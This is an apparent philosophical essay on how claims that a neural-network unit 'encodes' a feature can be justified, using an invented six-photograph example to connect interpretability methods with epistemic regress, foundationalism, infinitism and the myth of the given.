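# Epistemic Regress and the Justification of Claims About Neural Network Representations

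## The claim that a neuron or circuit encodes a feature

The epistemic regress problem in philosophy is that any reason given for a belief can itself be questioned, with no obvious place to stop. The problem also applies to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, because many results in that field are encoding claims. These are claims that some part of the network encodes some feature, for example that a neuron detects curves or that a pattern of activity stands for a city. Researchers base encoding claims on numbers they record from the network, which they must interpret before they can use them as evidence.

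### Neurons, directions and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, combines numbers from the previous layer using weights set during training, then outputs a single number called its activation. An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a label. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word fragment.

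The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the units (a lot of unit 1, a little of unit 2, and so on), and the activation along it is a single number. Researchers turned to directions because many single neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is active only rarely. A circuit is a group of neurons or directions, along with the connections between them, that carries out part of the computation.

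To find out what a neuron or direction stands for, a researcher can start with a concept and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular, from the network's activations. A researcher can also start without a concept and train a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few active units, called latents, drawn from a large set. The researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a latent and proposes a meaning for it. The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-latent autoencoder inserted, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

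In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an activation, for instance by setting a unit to zero or copying in its value from another input, and observes what changes downstream.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: take the network apart, describe what the parts do, and check the descriptions. Encoding claims belong to the second step, and Sharkey and colleagues are careful to call them hypotheses.

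### Six photographs

Here is an invented example. A researcher feeds six photographs to an image classifier and writes down the value of unit 12 on each.

| Photograph | Shows a curve? | Value of unit 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | yes | 3.7 |
| Coffee cup from above | yes | 3.1 |
| Octagonal tile | no | 2.8 |
| Crescent moon | yes | 2.4 |
| Brick wall | no | 0.3 |
| Ruled paper | no | 0.1 |

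The right-hand column holds activation readouts. The figure 3.7 is neither true nor false, any more than the length of a table is.

An activation report such as "Unit 12 had the value 3.7 on the photograph of the wheel" can be false. The researcher may have logged the wrong layer or fed in a cropped copy of the picture, but such mistakes are easy to check for. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it perfectly repeatable, which few other sciences can match. But they compare features to subatomic particles, which nobody sees and which physicists had to posit to explain what they did see.

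The encoding claim, "Unit 12 encodes curves," goes well beyond the six reports. It covers photographs that nobody has shown to the network, and on most accounts of representation it implies something about what later layers do with the unit's value. A person supplied the middle column of the table, which makes the claim tempting, by looking at the pictures and deciding that the wheel has a curve and the tile does not.

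### Vehicle and content

Researchers tend to use "feature" for both of the things that an encoding claim connects, the state that does the representing and what it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to interpretability in a post that collects examples of both uses. In a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, for example, a left-facing curve is a visual feature, which puts the feature in the picture. Elsewhere in the paper, curve detectors "are a feature", which puts it in the network.

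Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that what a model represents and which of its states are the vehicles of that representation should be kept apart because they are separate research questions. A researcher can be wrong about either. The classifier might represent curves, but along a direction to which unit 12 is only one contributor. Or unit 12 might be a vehicle, but represent rims rather than curves.

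### Three conditions for representation

In machine learning people often call any internal state of a network a "representation", and in that loose sense unit 12 represents something by default. Encoding claims are meant to explain behaviour, so they need a stricter sense. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into something that an experimenter could test:

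- the state carries information about the feature;
- the network uses that information to perform its task;
- the state can, at least in principle, misrepresent the feature.

She writes about language models but intends the account for neural networks more widely. She calls the conditions building blocks, which philosophers with different theories will combine differently, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a similar account, with four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation. They cover information and its use in some detail but have no separate clause on misrepresentation.

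#### Information

Smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature, to borrow two examples from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Harding measures this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property, h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty in bits about the property before the activation is known, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward.

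Half of the six photographs show a curve, so H(Z) is 1 bit. We can sort the readouts into high (above 2) and low. Neither of the two photographs with low readouts has a curve, so a low readout leaves no uncertainty. Three of the four photographs with high readouts have a curve, so a high readout leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 4/6 × 0.81, or about 0.54 bits, so the sorted readouts carry about 0.46 bits of information about curves.

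That result covers only six photographs, though, and the condition concerns the whole range of inputs on which the network does its job. Skipping the sorting shows why six are too few. All six values differ, so each one identifies its photograph. The readouts therefore carry complete information about curves and about any other property of these pictures, such as whether the photographer was left-handed. Experimenters guard against this by testing a probe on inputs that were not used to train it. The probe's average cross-entropy loss sets an upper limit on H(Z | h), so a probe that predicts well on new inputs sets a lower limit on the mutual information.

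A single activation value, such as 3.7, carries no information in this sense, because a constant cannot reduce uncertainty. The value is informative only relative to the values the unit takes on other inputs. Harding therefore treats the whole pattern of activations across a task as the vehicle.

Carrying information about something is also not enough to represent it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, that if it were, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. Information also doesn't determine which one thing a cell represents. The review's example is the simple cells of the visual cortex, which textbooks describe as edge detectors. Such a cell's firing correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world and an element of some texture, so on a purely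 informational view the cell represents all three at once. The same ambiguity arises for Unit 12. Suppose that the wheel, the cup, the tile and the moon each appear alone against a plain background, while the bricks and the ruled lines fill the frame. The sorted readouts then match "one object on a plain background" without exception, and the six numbers support that claim better than the one about curves.

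#### Use

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, reports that researchers have taken a good score to indicate, among other things, the quality, readability or extractability of information. None of these three is the same as the network using the information. Yetman gives the example of his map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory where it was printed. People using the map to find their way don't rely on the information about the ink.

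Baker and colleagues add further steps in between. Information may be irrelevant to a system's task, or it may be in a format that later stages could not read. For example, the signals that leave the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a simple linear classifier cannot extract it until the brain has reformatted the signals. Even information that is relevant and easy to decode can have no effect on later processing.

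The invented unit's readouts do little to show whether the network uses them. A second network could be identical to the first up to and including unit 12, but have a weight of zero on every connection leading out of that unit. Its readouts on the six photographs would be the same (3.7, 3.1, 2.8, 2.4, 0.3 and 0.1), but nothing the second network does would depend on them. Checking the outgoing weights would tell these two networks apart, but where effects run through many layers, researchers usually have to intervene.

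To test whether a network uses the information an activation carries about a property, Harding proposes reducing that information, leaving everything else about the activation unchanged, and checking whether the network does its task worse. Both reducing the information and leaving everything else unchanged are difficult. The activation has to carry less information for the later layers, and nobody knows how those layers extract information from it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers and requires that the change make the output of every plausible stand-in less certain. She leaves open the problem of which probes are plausible stand-ins.

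Removing one property from an activation without changing others is also hard. Harding imagines a language model that has to supply the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the model no longer reliably chooses "waves" over "wave". This suggests that the model was using that information, but the intervention may also have scrambled information about sentence structure, which could have caused the change in output. To rule this out, the researcher trains more probes, for sentence structure and whatever else might matter, and checks that the intervention doesn't change their predictions. Nobody can do this for every property, so any real test covers a chosen few.

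The gap between decoding and use has caused trouble in practice. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Williams and colleagues describe what followed. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes of this kind generalised poorly. They also argued that a state carrying information about truth is not a belief unless it drives behaviour that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then assembled new datasets to address the poor generalisation and ran interventions to address the objection about behaviour.

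#### Misrepresentation

Harding distinguishes misrepresentation in a network from a failure to carry information. In a case of misrepresentation, the pattern of activations still carries information about the property, but on this particular input the later layers use the activation as a sign of something false. Similarly, a working thermometer that shows 40 degrees because somebody is holding a match under it misrepresents the temperature of the room. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees does not, because it has stopped carrying information about the temperature.

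Correlation alone gives no standard for calling anything an error, and on some definitions it rules error out. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that if representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

Unit 12's value for the octagonal tile, 2.8, is higher than its value for the moon. Someone who claims that the unit encodes curves will say that it misrepresented the tile as curved. Someone else may say that it encodes "curve or octagon" and represented the tile correctly. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must address it. Teleosemantics, the best-known family of replies, appeals to function. It holds that a state represents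 whatever evolution, or a history of successful use, has shaped it to track. For a neural network, the obvious counterpart to these processes is training. Harding thinks this approach is promising but not simple, since current language models go through several rounds of training with different objectives.

We can't tell from the six numbers alone which photograph the unit got wrong, because the answer depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 2 wrongly counts the tile as curved, while a cut-off of 3 gets the tile right but misclassifies the moon. Both cut-offs sort five of the six photographs correctly.

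Harding's test again requires an intervention. The researcher pushes the activation towards the value that would make the stand-in probes give the correct answer, holds the other properties steady, and checks whether the output improves. In her hypothetical example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that some internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting that state towards "noun" should raise the probability BERT assigns to the sentence being grammatical. For the tile, the researcher would lower unit 12 to a value typical of straight-edged pictures and check whether the classifier labels the tile more accurately. The table cannot replace this experiment because it contains no labels from the classifier.

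None of these tests gives a definite yes or no, and Harding accepts that representation will come in degrees. She also allows that when two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

### From the numbers to the claim

If unit 12 does encode curves, a researcher who claimed this after one look at the table would be right, but would still be guessing, because the claim would lack justification. A person is justified in believing something when they have good enough grounds for thinking it true. A justified belief can still turn out to be false.

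The simplest kind of ground is a premise in an argument, and a premise must be propositional, meaning that it can be true or false. "All birds fly" qualifies even though it is false. Activation reports and encoding claims also qualify, but the readout 3.7 by itself does not.

The state of unit 12 might itself be propositional, but the researcher could know that its content on the wheel photograph was "there is a curve here" only by having already established an encoding claim. Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, do allow that networks may represent whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, as well as objects and properties.

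Reports of a network's readouts can serve as premises for the claim that a unit encodes a feature, though the readouts themselves cannot. These reports are about as secure as empirical statements get, but "unit 12 had the value 3.7" does not mention curves, and neither do six such reports together. Interventions add reports of the same sort, for example that the probability of the label "bicycle" fell from 0.9 to 0.6 when unit 12 was set to zero. To conclude from such reports that the unit encodes a particular feature, the researcher needs a further claim about what the numbers indicate. This might be that a certain kind of probe reads the activation in the way the later layers do, or that changing unit 12 did not alter the network's other information. These claims are also interpretations of the network, so we can ask what supports them too.

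## The regress of justification

The philosopher Richard Fumerton holds that an argument from evidence justifies a conclusion only if the person making it meets two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets them out as the principle of inferential justification. To be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be:

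1. justified in believing E; and
2. justified in believing that E makes P probable.

An example supports each clause. Someone predicts that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, but admits under questioning that the cancer is only a hunch. The prediction is then no better justified than the hunch. Someone else makes the same prediction because the lifeline on Fred's palm is short. Anyone can see that the line is short, but this person has no reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life.

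### What the principle requires for unit 12

Applying the principle to a neural network goes beyond the existing literature, which uses examples about cancers, palm lines and poisons. For the invented classifier, P is "unit 12 encodes curves", and E is the table, which consists of six activation reports and a person's judgement about which photographs show a curve.

The first clause requires the researcher to be justified in believing the reports. If a colleague doubts that unit 12 had the value 3.7 for the photograph of the wheel, the researcher can check the logging code or run the photograph through the network again. In principle the colleague could go on doubting forever, but each answer is either another report of the same kind or an ordinary belief about files and computers. None of these answers depends on what the unit represents.

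The second clause requires a bridging claim, meaning a claim that readouts of a certain kind make an encoding claim probable. Here the bridging claim might be that a unit probably encodes curves if its values are above 2 on most curved pictures and near zero on most others. The table doesn't support this claim, just as the length of Fred's lifeline doesn't support palmistry.

Suppose the researcher cites an earlier study of fifty units with similar patterns, in which forty turned out to encode the feature their readouts suggested. The colleague can ask how the earlier team knew what those forty units encoded. If the team set each unit to zero and watched which labels became less probable, they relied on another bridging claim, that such a change reveals what a unit encodes. The colleague can also ask why results from fifty other units should apply to this one.

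According to the encyclopedia entry, if every justified belief needs an inference behind it, the claim that E makes P probable needs a reason, F. The claim that F supports that claim needs another reason, G, and F and G each need reasons of their own. A person would have to complete infinitely many infinite chains of reasoning to be justified in believing anything.

This makes the bridging claim much harder to justify than the activation reports. The belief that hemlock kills, another of the entry's examples, is easier to check. People can observe who drank hemlock and, separately, who died, and they can easily recognise death without a theory of poisons. A researcher can observe unit 12's readouts and the effects of changing them, but cannot directly observe whether the unit encodes curves. A check on one bridging claim relies on another, except perhaps in a network built to encode something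 known in advance. The second claim may be no safer than the first. Harding, for instance, leaves open which probes her tests should use.

### The argument and its possible endings

*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017), a book on probability and infinite chains of reasons, traces the regress problem to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. A person who is asked to justify a belief, and then to justify each reason given, can continue without end, stop somewhere or go round in a circle. Agrippa's followers thought that none of these options justified the original belief, and recommended suspending judgement.

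Most later philosophers have used the same three options to argue for a particular kind of stopping point. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, lays out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A justified belief either depends on other beliefs for its justification or does not. If it does not, it is basic.
2. If it does, the chain of supporting beliefs stops at an unjustified belief, stops at a basic belief, returns to a belief already in the chain, or never ends.
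3. An unjustified belief cannot justify another.
4. A circular chain cannot justify a belief.
5. An endless chain cannot justify a belief.
6. So every justified belief is basic or rests ultimately on basic beliefs.
7. Some beliefs are justified.
8. So some beliefs are basic.

The conclusion is foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs and that all other justified beliefs rest on them. Steps 1 and 2 only list the possibilities, so an opponent has to reject step 3, 4, 5 or 7.

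Few people reject step 3. Hasan imagines someone over six feet tall who believes that aliens have abducted every human over six feet tall. It follows that aliens have abducted this person, but that conclusion is no more justified than the belief about tall people. A research group that names units after the pictures that activate them most, only because other groups do so, is in a similar position. The custom may be good, but the group would need some reason to think so.

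Activation reports seem to be good stopping points, but only for the chain of reasons for E. There is a separate dispute about whether the readouts behind these reports can justify anything, since readouts are neither true nor false. The chain of reasons for the bridging claim needs its own stopping point. Typical basic beliefs, such as the belief that one has a headache or feels tired, do not seem to rest on any other belief, but every bridging claim about unit 12 does.

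Interpreting a network can easily lead to circular reasoning. A researcher might decide that a unit in a later layer detects wheels, partly because it receives a strong signal from unit 12, "the curve unit". The same researcher might then cite the connection to the wheel detector as evidence that unit 12 encodes curves. The usual objection is that if the claim about unit 12 was already justified, it did not need support from the wheel claim, and if it was not, it could not support the wheel claim. Coherentists reply that justification belongs to a whole system of beliefs rather than passing from one belief to the next. Smithies (2014) points out in *Can Foundationalism Solve the Regress Problem?* that defenders of endless chains of justification tend to say something similar.

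Step 7, which rules out scepticism, is hard to deny as a claim about beliefs in general, since someone who thinks that no belief is justified cannot be justified in thinking so. But this reasoning doesn't rule out scepticism about encoding claims alone. A sceptic could accept activation reports, the rest of computer science and most everyday beliefs, and still hold that nobody has yet been justified in saying what a unit encodes. This position is not self-defeating. To show that it is wrong, researchers would have to produce a justified encoding claim, which a general argument about the structure of justification does not provide.

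### Having a justification and being able to show it

Both clauses of the principle are controversial, the second more so. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, William Alston accepts that a person who believes P on the basis of E must be justified in believing E, that E must in fact support P, and that the belief in E must produce or sustain the belief in P in the right way. But he denies that the person must also be justified in believing that E supports P.

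Alston's dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him getting out the chain. The dog has no concept of evidence, so it has no beliefs about whether chains are evidence of walks. Similarly, a man might read the local newspaper and assume, without ever thinking about it, that it is a reliable source of local news. If the paper is reliable, Alston sees no reason to deny that the man learns what has been happening in town.

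Alston thinks the demand for a belief about the connection seems plausible because people confuse being justified in believing P with being justified in believing that one is justified in believing P. The man with the newspaper needs a view about its reliability to establish that his beliefs about the town are justified, but he can have justified beliefs about the town without one. Alston also warns against confusing being justified with showing that one is. He uses the distinction between levels to answer an old sceptical argument that every justified belief requires a justified belief in some principle of justification, which requires another principle, and so on. He replies that the principle has to be valid but the believer need not know anything about it, so the "regress never gets started".

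*Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification* (2002) also traces the principle's appeal partly to a level confusion, and argues that the principle should be rejected because it leads to scepticism about all inference. The paper's alternative concerns what must be true for an inference to justify its conclusion, rather than what the person must be justified in believing about the inference.

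On Alston's view, a researcher could be justified in making the encoding claim about unit 12 without being able to defend a bridging claim. Justification would depend only on whether readouts like those in the table make it probable that a unit encodes curves, and whether the researcher inferred the claim from them in the right way.

Defenders of the principle respond by changing the palm-reading case. Suppose that lifelines really do predict length of life, but the palm reader has no more reason to believe this than before. The connection Alston asks for now exists, but the prediction about Fred still seems unjustified. This is a judgment about the prediction itself, not about a further belief that the prediction is justified. Similarly, someone who sees Fred drink hemlock but has only a hunch that it is poisonous seems unjustified in predicting his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia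 of Philosophy, defenders of the principle can therefore distinguish the two levels and still insist on the second clause. Some philosophers prefer a weaker version, which requires the person to be aware of the connection in some way but not to have a belief about it.

The dog and the palm reader support opposite conclusions, and it is hard to find a principle that fits both. Interpretability researchers need bridging claims either way. A paper that attributes a feature to a unit is an attempt to show other people that the attribution is justified, and Alston thinks that showing this requires further reasons. He also accepts that someone who takes another person's word for an observation must be justified in supposing that the other person was justified. A reader who accepts an encoding claim on a paper's authority is in the same position. Even on Alston's view, the readouts must support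 the claim, which is doubtful for unit 12 as long as "one object on a plain background" fits them better.

### Infinitism

Infinitists reject step 5 of the argument and hold that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief. Aristotle knew of this idea but dismissed it, as did almost everyone after him until Peter Klein began defending it in a series of articles in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* gives two conditions that infinitists place on a chain of reasons for a claim Q. No reason in the chain can be Q itself or a statement that includes Q, and no reason is good enough without a further reason behind it. Together these conditions rule out circles and stopping points, so the chain has to be endless.

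Infinitists distinguish propositional justification, which is having good reasons for a belief, from doxastic justification, which is believing it on the basis of those reasons. Klein holds that the reasons available for a claim must be endless, but that a person need only give as many as the situation calls for. People stop giving reasons for ordinary causes, he writes: "We get tired. We have to eat. We have satisfied the enquirers. We die."

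Infinitists also think that reasoning can create justification as well as pass it on. If somebody challenges Q and its defender offers a good reason R, Q is better justified than before, even though nobody has yet supported R. Klein's main argument starts from such a challenge. Repeating Q would beg the question, and refusing to go beyond R would be arbitrary once somebody has legitimately questioned R. Only a new reason will help, and if that reason is legitimately questioned, it will need another.

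Jeremy Fantl bases a different argument on two features of justification, that it comes in degrees and that it could in principle be complete, meaning that nothing could increase it. Infinitists can explain the degrees by the length of the chain of reasons, since each added reason makes the claim at its head more justified. A claim would be completely justified if there were an endless supply of reasons to answer every possible challenge.

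Fantl argues that foundationalists cannot explain both how justification comes in degrees and how it can be complete. If a basic belief is justified simply by being true, they cannot explain the degrees, because truth has none. If it is justified by some further property, such as coming from a reliable source, then learning that the source is perfectly reliable would justify it further, so its justification was not complete. Foundationalists have replied that truth may come in degrees. They have also proposed that a belief is completely justified when infinitely many independent lines of support each justify it adequately.

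Infinitism has some appeal as a description of research. Evidence for an encoding claim accumulates in the way Fantl suggests, as a team tests more photographs, then trains a probe, then intervenes on the network. No result settles the question permanently, and a critic can always ask for another experiment.

One of the main objections to infinitism that Hasan discusses is that human minds are finite. Infinitists answer that people are disposed to accept indefinitely many things they have never considered, such as that bananas are not carburettors, and that a reason can be available in this sense. This answer seems weaker for interpretability. A researcher may well accept any number of arithmetical truths on first considering them, but the tenth reason for a bridging claim would usually have to come from an experiment that nobody has done.

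Another objection to infinitism is that endless chains are too easy to construct. Every statement has an endless series of other statements that would support it, and so does its denial. Infinitists therefore require the reasons to be available to the person and connected in the right way with what the person already believes.

Hasan takes a different problem more seriously. Even if somebody would accept every reason in an endless series, the length of the series doesn't make the claim it supports more likely to be true. Klein's view that justification emerges from the chain as a whole answers critics who say that each reason is only as good as the one behind it, but as Hasan points out, it doesn't explain what the whole chain has to do with the truth. Suppose two researchers disagree about unit 12. One defends "curve" and the other "one object on a plain background", and both have a further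 reply to every challenge. If an endless supply of replies were enough for justification, both would be justified. An infinitist could add that the replies must tend to be true, but Hasan objects that this requirement has no clear connection with infinitism.

### A chain of probabilities

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought endless chains failed for a mathematical reason. In 1929 he argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. If a claim is probable only given a second claim, which is probable only given a third, and so on, then finding its probability means multiplying fractions without end, and the product shrinks to zero. If every link has a probability of 0.99, for example, the product is about 0.37 after 100 links and below 0.01 after 500. Hans Reichenbach disagreed, and the two argued about it for some twenty years.

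Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that Lewis made a mistake. He left out the chance that a claim is true even though the reason given for it is false. Call the claim A0 and the reason A1. Let a be the probability of A0 if A1 is true, and b the probability of A0 if A1 is false. Then:

P(A0) = a × P(A1) + b × (1 − P(A1)) = b + (a − b)P(A1)

Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis remained unconvinced and challenged Reichenbach to produce an endless chain whose probability settled at a value other than zero, but Reichenbach died in 1953 without producing one.

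Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply one, using bacteria. Suppose that a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she did not. A0 is the claim that a particular bacterium has the trait, A1 that its mother had it, A2 that its grandmother did, and so on. So a is 0.99 and b is 0.04 at every link. Putting the formula for P(A1) into the formula for P(A0), and repeating this for n links, gives:

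P(A0) = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + … + b(a − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + (a − b)ⁿP(An)

The only unknown is P(An), the probability of the last claim in the chain. It is multiplied by (a − b)ⁿ, here 0.95ⁿ, which gets closer to zero with every link. As the chain grows, the sum of the terms in b approaches b/(1 − a + b), which is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. The table shows how much the last claim matters in chains of different lengths.

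| Links | Weight of the last claim | P(A0) if the last claim is false | P(A0) if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.795 | 0.801 |

Whether the last claim is true decides nearly everything in a chain with one link, but makes almost no difference in a chain with a hundred. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations", and they think it answers Michael Bergmann's argument that Klein must either let an unjustified belief justify others or require people to hold infinitely many beliefs. If the influence of each further reason shrinks, a person can stop where the next reason would change too little to matter. Stopping there is not arbitrary, and it doesn't treat the last belief as a foundation.

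The result does not cover every chain. When a is 1 and b is 0 at every link, each claim is exactly as probable as the next, but the chain never determines a probability for any of them, so a regress of strict proofs would still need a starting point. The last claim also keeps its influence, however long the chain, if a and b vary from link to link and approach 1 and 0 quickly enough.

Real arguments about a network have a handful of links rather than a hundred, but the links are also much weaker than 0.99 and 0.04, so the last claim's weight shrinks faster. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.3, that weight halves at each link and is down to 0.03 after five. The probability of A0 then settles near 0.6.

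### Where a and b come from

Once the last claim no longer affects the result, a and b determine it entirely, and small errors in them matter a great deal. In the limit, the odds in favour of A0 are b to 1 − a. With a fixed at 0.99, the probability of A0 is 0.5 when b is 0.01, 0.8 when b is 0.04, and 0.9 when b is 0.09.

For bacteria, a laboratory technician finds the values by testing many mothers and their offspring and counting how often the trait appears in offspring whose mothers had it and in offspring whose mothers did not. Atkinson and Peijnenburg rely on this to explain how an endless chain can be about the world. They contrast it with a fairy tale in which the power to turn a prince into a frog runs in families. The tale could have the same structure and numbers, but there would be no evidence outside the story for those numbers.

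They expect foundationalists to object that they have only replaced one basic belief with infinitely many conditional probabilities. They reply in part that conditional probabilities are a different sort of thing, because a conditional probability describes what to expect if something else is true without asserting that it is true. They also allow that anyone can question a or b, and that further chains of reasons could then support those values. They do not much mind if someone calls the result a kind of foundationalism.

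The complaint has more force for unit 12. At the link between the activation reports and the encoding claim, a is the probability that the unit encodes curves given those reports, which is a bridging claim in numerical form. The mathematics shows that an endless chain can give the encoding claim a definite probability, but only if the probabilities at the links are already given. Anyone who accepts the second clause of Fumerton's principle will ask what justifies those probabilities, and a further chain would introduce more that need justifying.

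The technician could find the values for bacteria by counting because they can test mother and daughter separately. To count units in the same way, a researcher would need a sample of units with readouts like unit 12's and a way to tell which of those units actually encode curves. If the researcher does this by reading activations and applying another bridging claim, the count depends on the same kind of claim it was meant to support.

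## Activation readouts as non-propositional evidence

Foundationalists have traditionally looked for basic beliefs in experience. Chisholm's *The Myth of the Given* divides the traditional view into the thesis that a person's knowledge is like a building that rests on its own foundation, and the thesis that this foundation consists at least partly of awareness of sensations or appearances, which philosophers called "the given". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism*, someone who seems to see a green golf course may doubt that the course is there, but supposedly cannot doubt that they have a sensation of green.

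Activation readouts look like a similar starting point for interpretability, because they come directly from the network and researchers can easily check them. But a readout is neither true nor false, and some philosophers deny that such a thing can justify a belief.

### The myth of the given

The best-known attack on the given came in 1956 from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. His first target was the theory that people are directly aware of sense data, such as a red patch in the visual field. On this theory, what a person senses is a particular thing, the patch. But what a person knows is always a fact, such as that the patch is red. Sellars thought that defenders of the theory were committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

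- Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- People do not have to learn how to sense things.
- People have to learn how to know that a thing is of a certain kind.

If sense-datum theorists give up the claim that sensing brings knowledge, sensing may still be necessary for knowledge, but it is not itself knowledge. If they say that people learn to sense, sense data no longer have much to do with ordinary tickles and itches. If they say that knowing what kind of thing something is takes no learning, they contradict most empiricists, who think it requires learned concepts.

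The choice is easier for unit 12, because recording the unit's value for a photograph clearly does not in itself tell a researcher what the unit encodes. A short script can record the value, and the person who wrote the script may have no idea what the network represents. A readout is therefore like a sensation that does not bring knowledge with it, though researchers may still need readouts to find out what unit 12 encodes.

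### BonJour's dilemma

Laurence BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, turned this line of thought into a dilemma, though he found it hard to be sure that Sellars had the same argument in mind. Suppose that a person's belief that a book is red rests on direct awareness of the book's being red. There are then three things to consider: the belief, the book's being red, and the awareness. BonJour's question is what sort of state the awareness is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

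1. The awareness either has assertive content, meaning that it presents something as being the case, or it does not.
2. If it has assertive content, it needs justification itself.
3. If it has no assertive content, it gives the person no reason to think that the belief is true.
4. So it cannot justify the belief without needing justification itself.

A defender of the given could propose a state halfway between a sensation and a belief, which justifies beliefs without needing justification. BonJour replies that anyone could end any regress this way. For example, someone could end the regress of causes by positing "semi-events", which cause other events but need no cause. He also argues that the assertive content that allows a state to justify a belief also makes the state need justification, so no state can have one property without the other. In his 1985 book, which Hauptli (2013) quotes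 at length in *Supplement to BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, BonJour extends the argument to any state that represents something, however primitive, because we can always ask whether the representation is accurate.

No published work seems to apply this dilemma directly to interpretability. To apply it to unit 12, we first have to decide which state is supposed to justify the encoding claim. It could be an activation report, which has assertive content, or a readout, which does not. The unit's own state is also a candidate, because when the network is shown the photograph of the wheel, that state might represent that there is a curve.

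If the unit does represent a curve, premise 2 applies, because the unit may misrepresent its input, as it perhaps does with the octagonal tile. In any case, a researcher could use what the unit represents as evidence only after establishing the encoding claim.

Some philosophers reject premise 2. Howard-Snyder, in *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument'*, denies that an experience needs justification just because it has representational content. The same seems true of a unit's activation in a network, since it makes no sense to ask whether unit 12 was justified in having the value 3.7. But we can still ask whether the researcher was justified in treating that value as a sign of a curve.

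BonJour criticises the view that a law-like connection with the facts can justify a belief even if the believer knows nothing about the connection. He compares such a believer to a thermometer. An observer who knew about the connection could use the person's beliefs to learn about the world, but the person would have no reason to think those beliefs true. In interpretability, the network takes the place of the thermometer and the researcher is the observer, so the researcher needs grounds for thinking that the connection holds.

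### Davidson on reasons and causes

Premise 3 is close to a thesis of Donald Davidson. As Constantinescu reports in *Davidson's Coherentism*, Davidson claims that only another belief can count as a reason for holding a belief. A sensation is not a belief or any other attitude towards a proposition, so Davidson concludes that it cannot be logically related to a belief. A sensation can cause a belief, but knowing what caused a belief does not tell us whether it is justified.

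Howard-Snyder, in *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea*, offers several reconstructions of this argument and rejects them all. One starts from the fact that sensations cause beliefs. Howard-Snyder replies that nobody thinks causing a belief is enough to justify it. Philosophers who hold that experience can justify a belief always add a further condition, such as that the experience makes the belief likely to be true.

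Another version of the argument concerns confirmation:

1. If a mental state justifies a belief, it confirms the belief.
2. Only an attitude towards a proposition can confirm a belief.
3. An experience is not an attitude towards a proposition.
4. So an experience cannot justify a belief.

Howard-Snyder's reply depends on what justification is. If it only requires fulfilling one's intellectual duties, a person who does their best with misleading evidence can have a justified belief that nothing confirms, so the first premise is false. If justification requires that the belief be likely to be true, the second premise is false. His example is a slightly painful pinch. Feeling the pain makes the belief "I feel pain" extremely likely to be true, although the pain is not an attitude towards any proposition.

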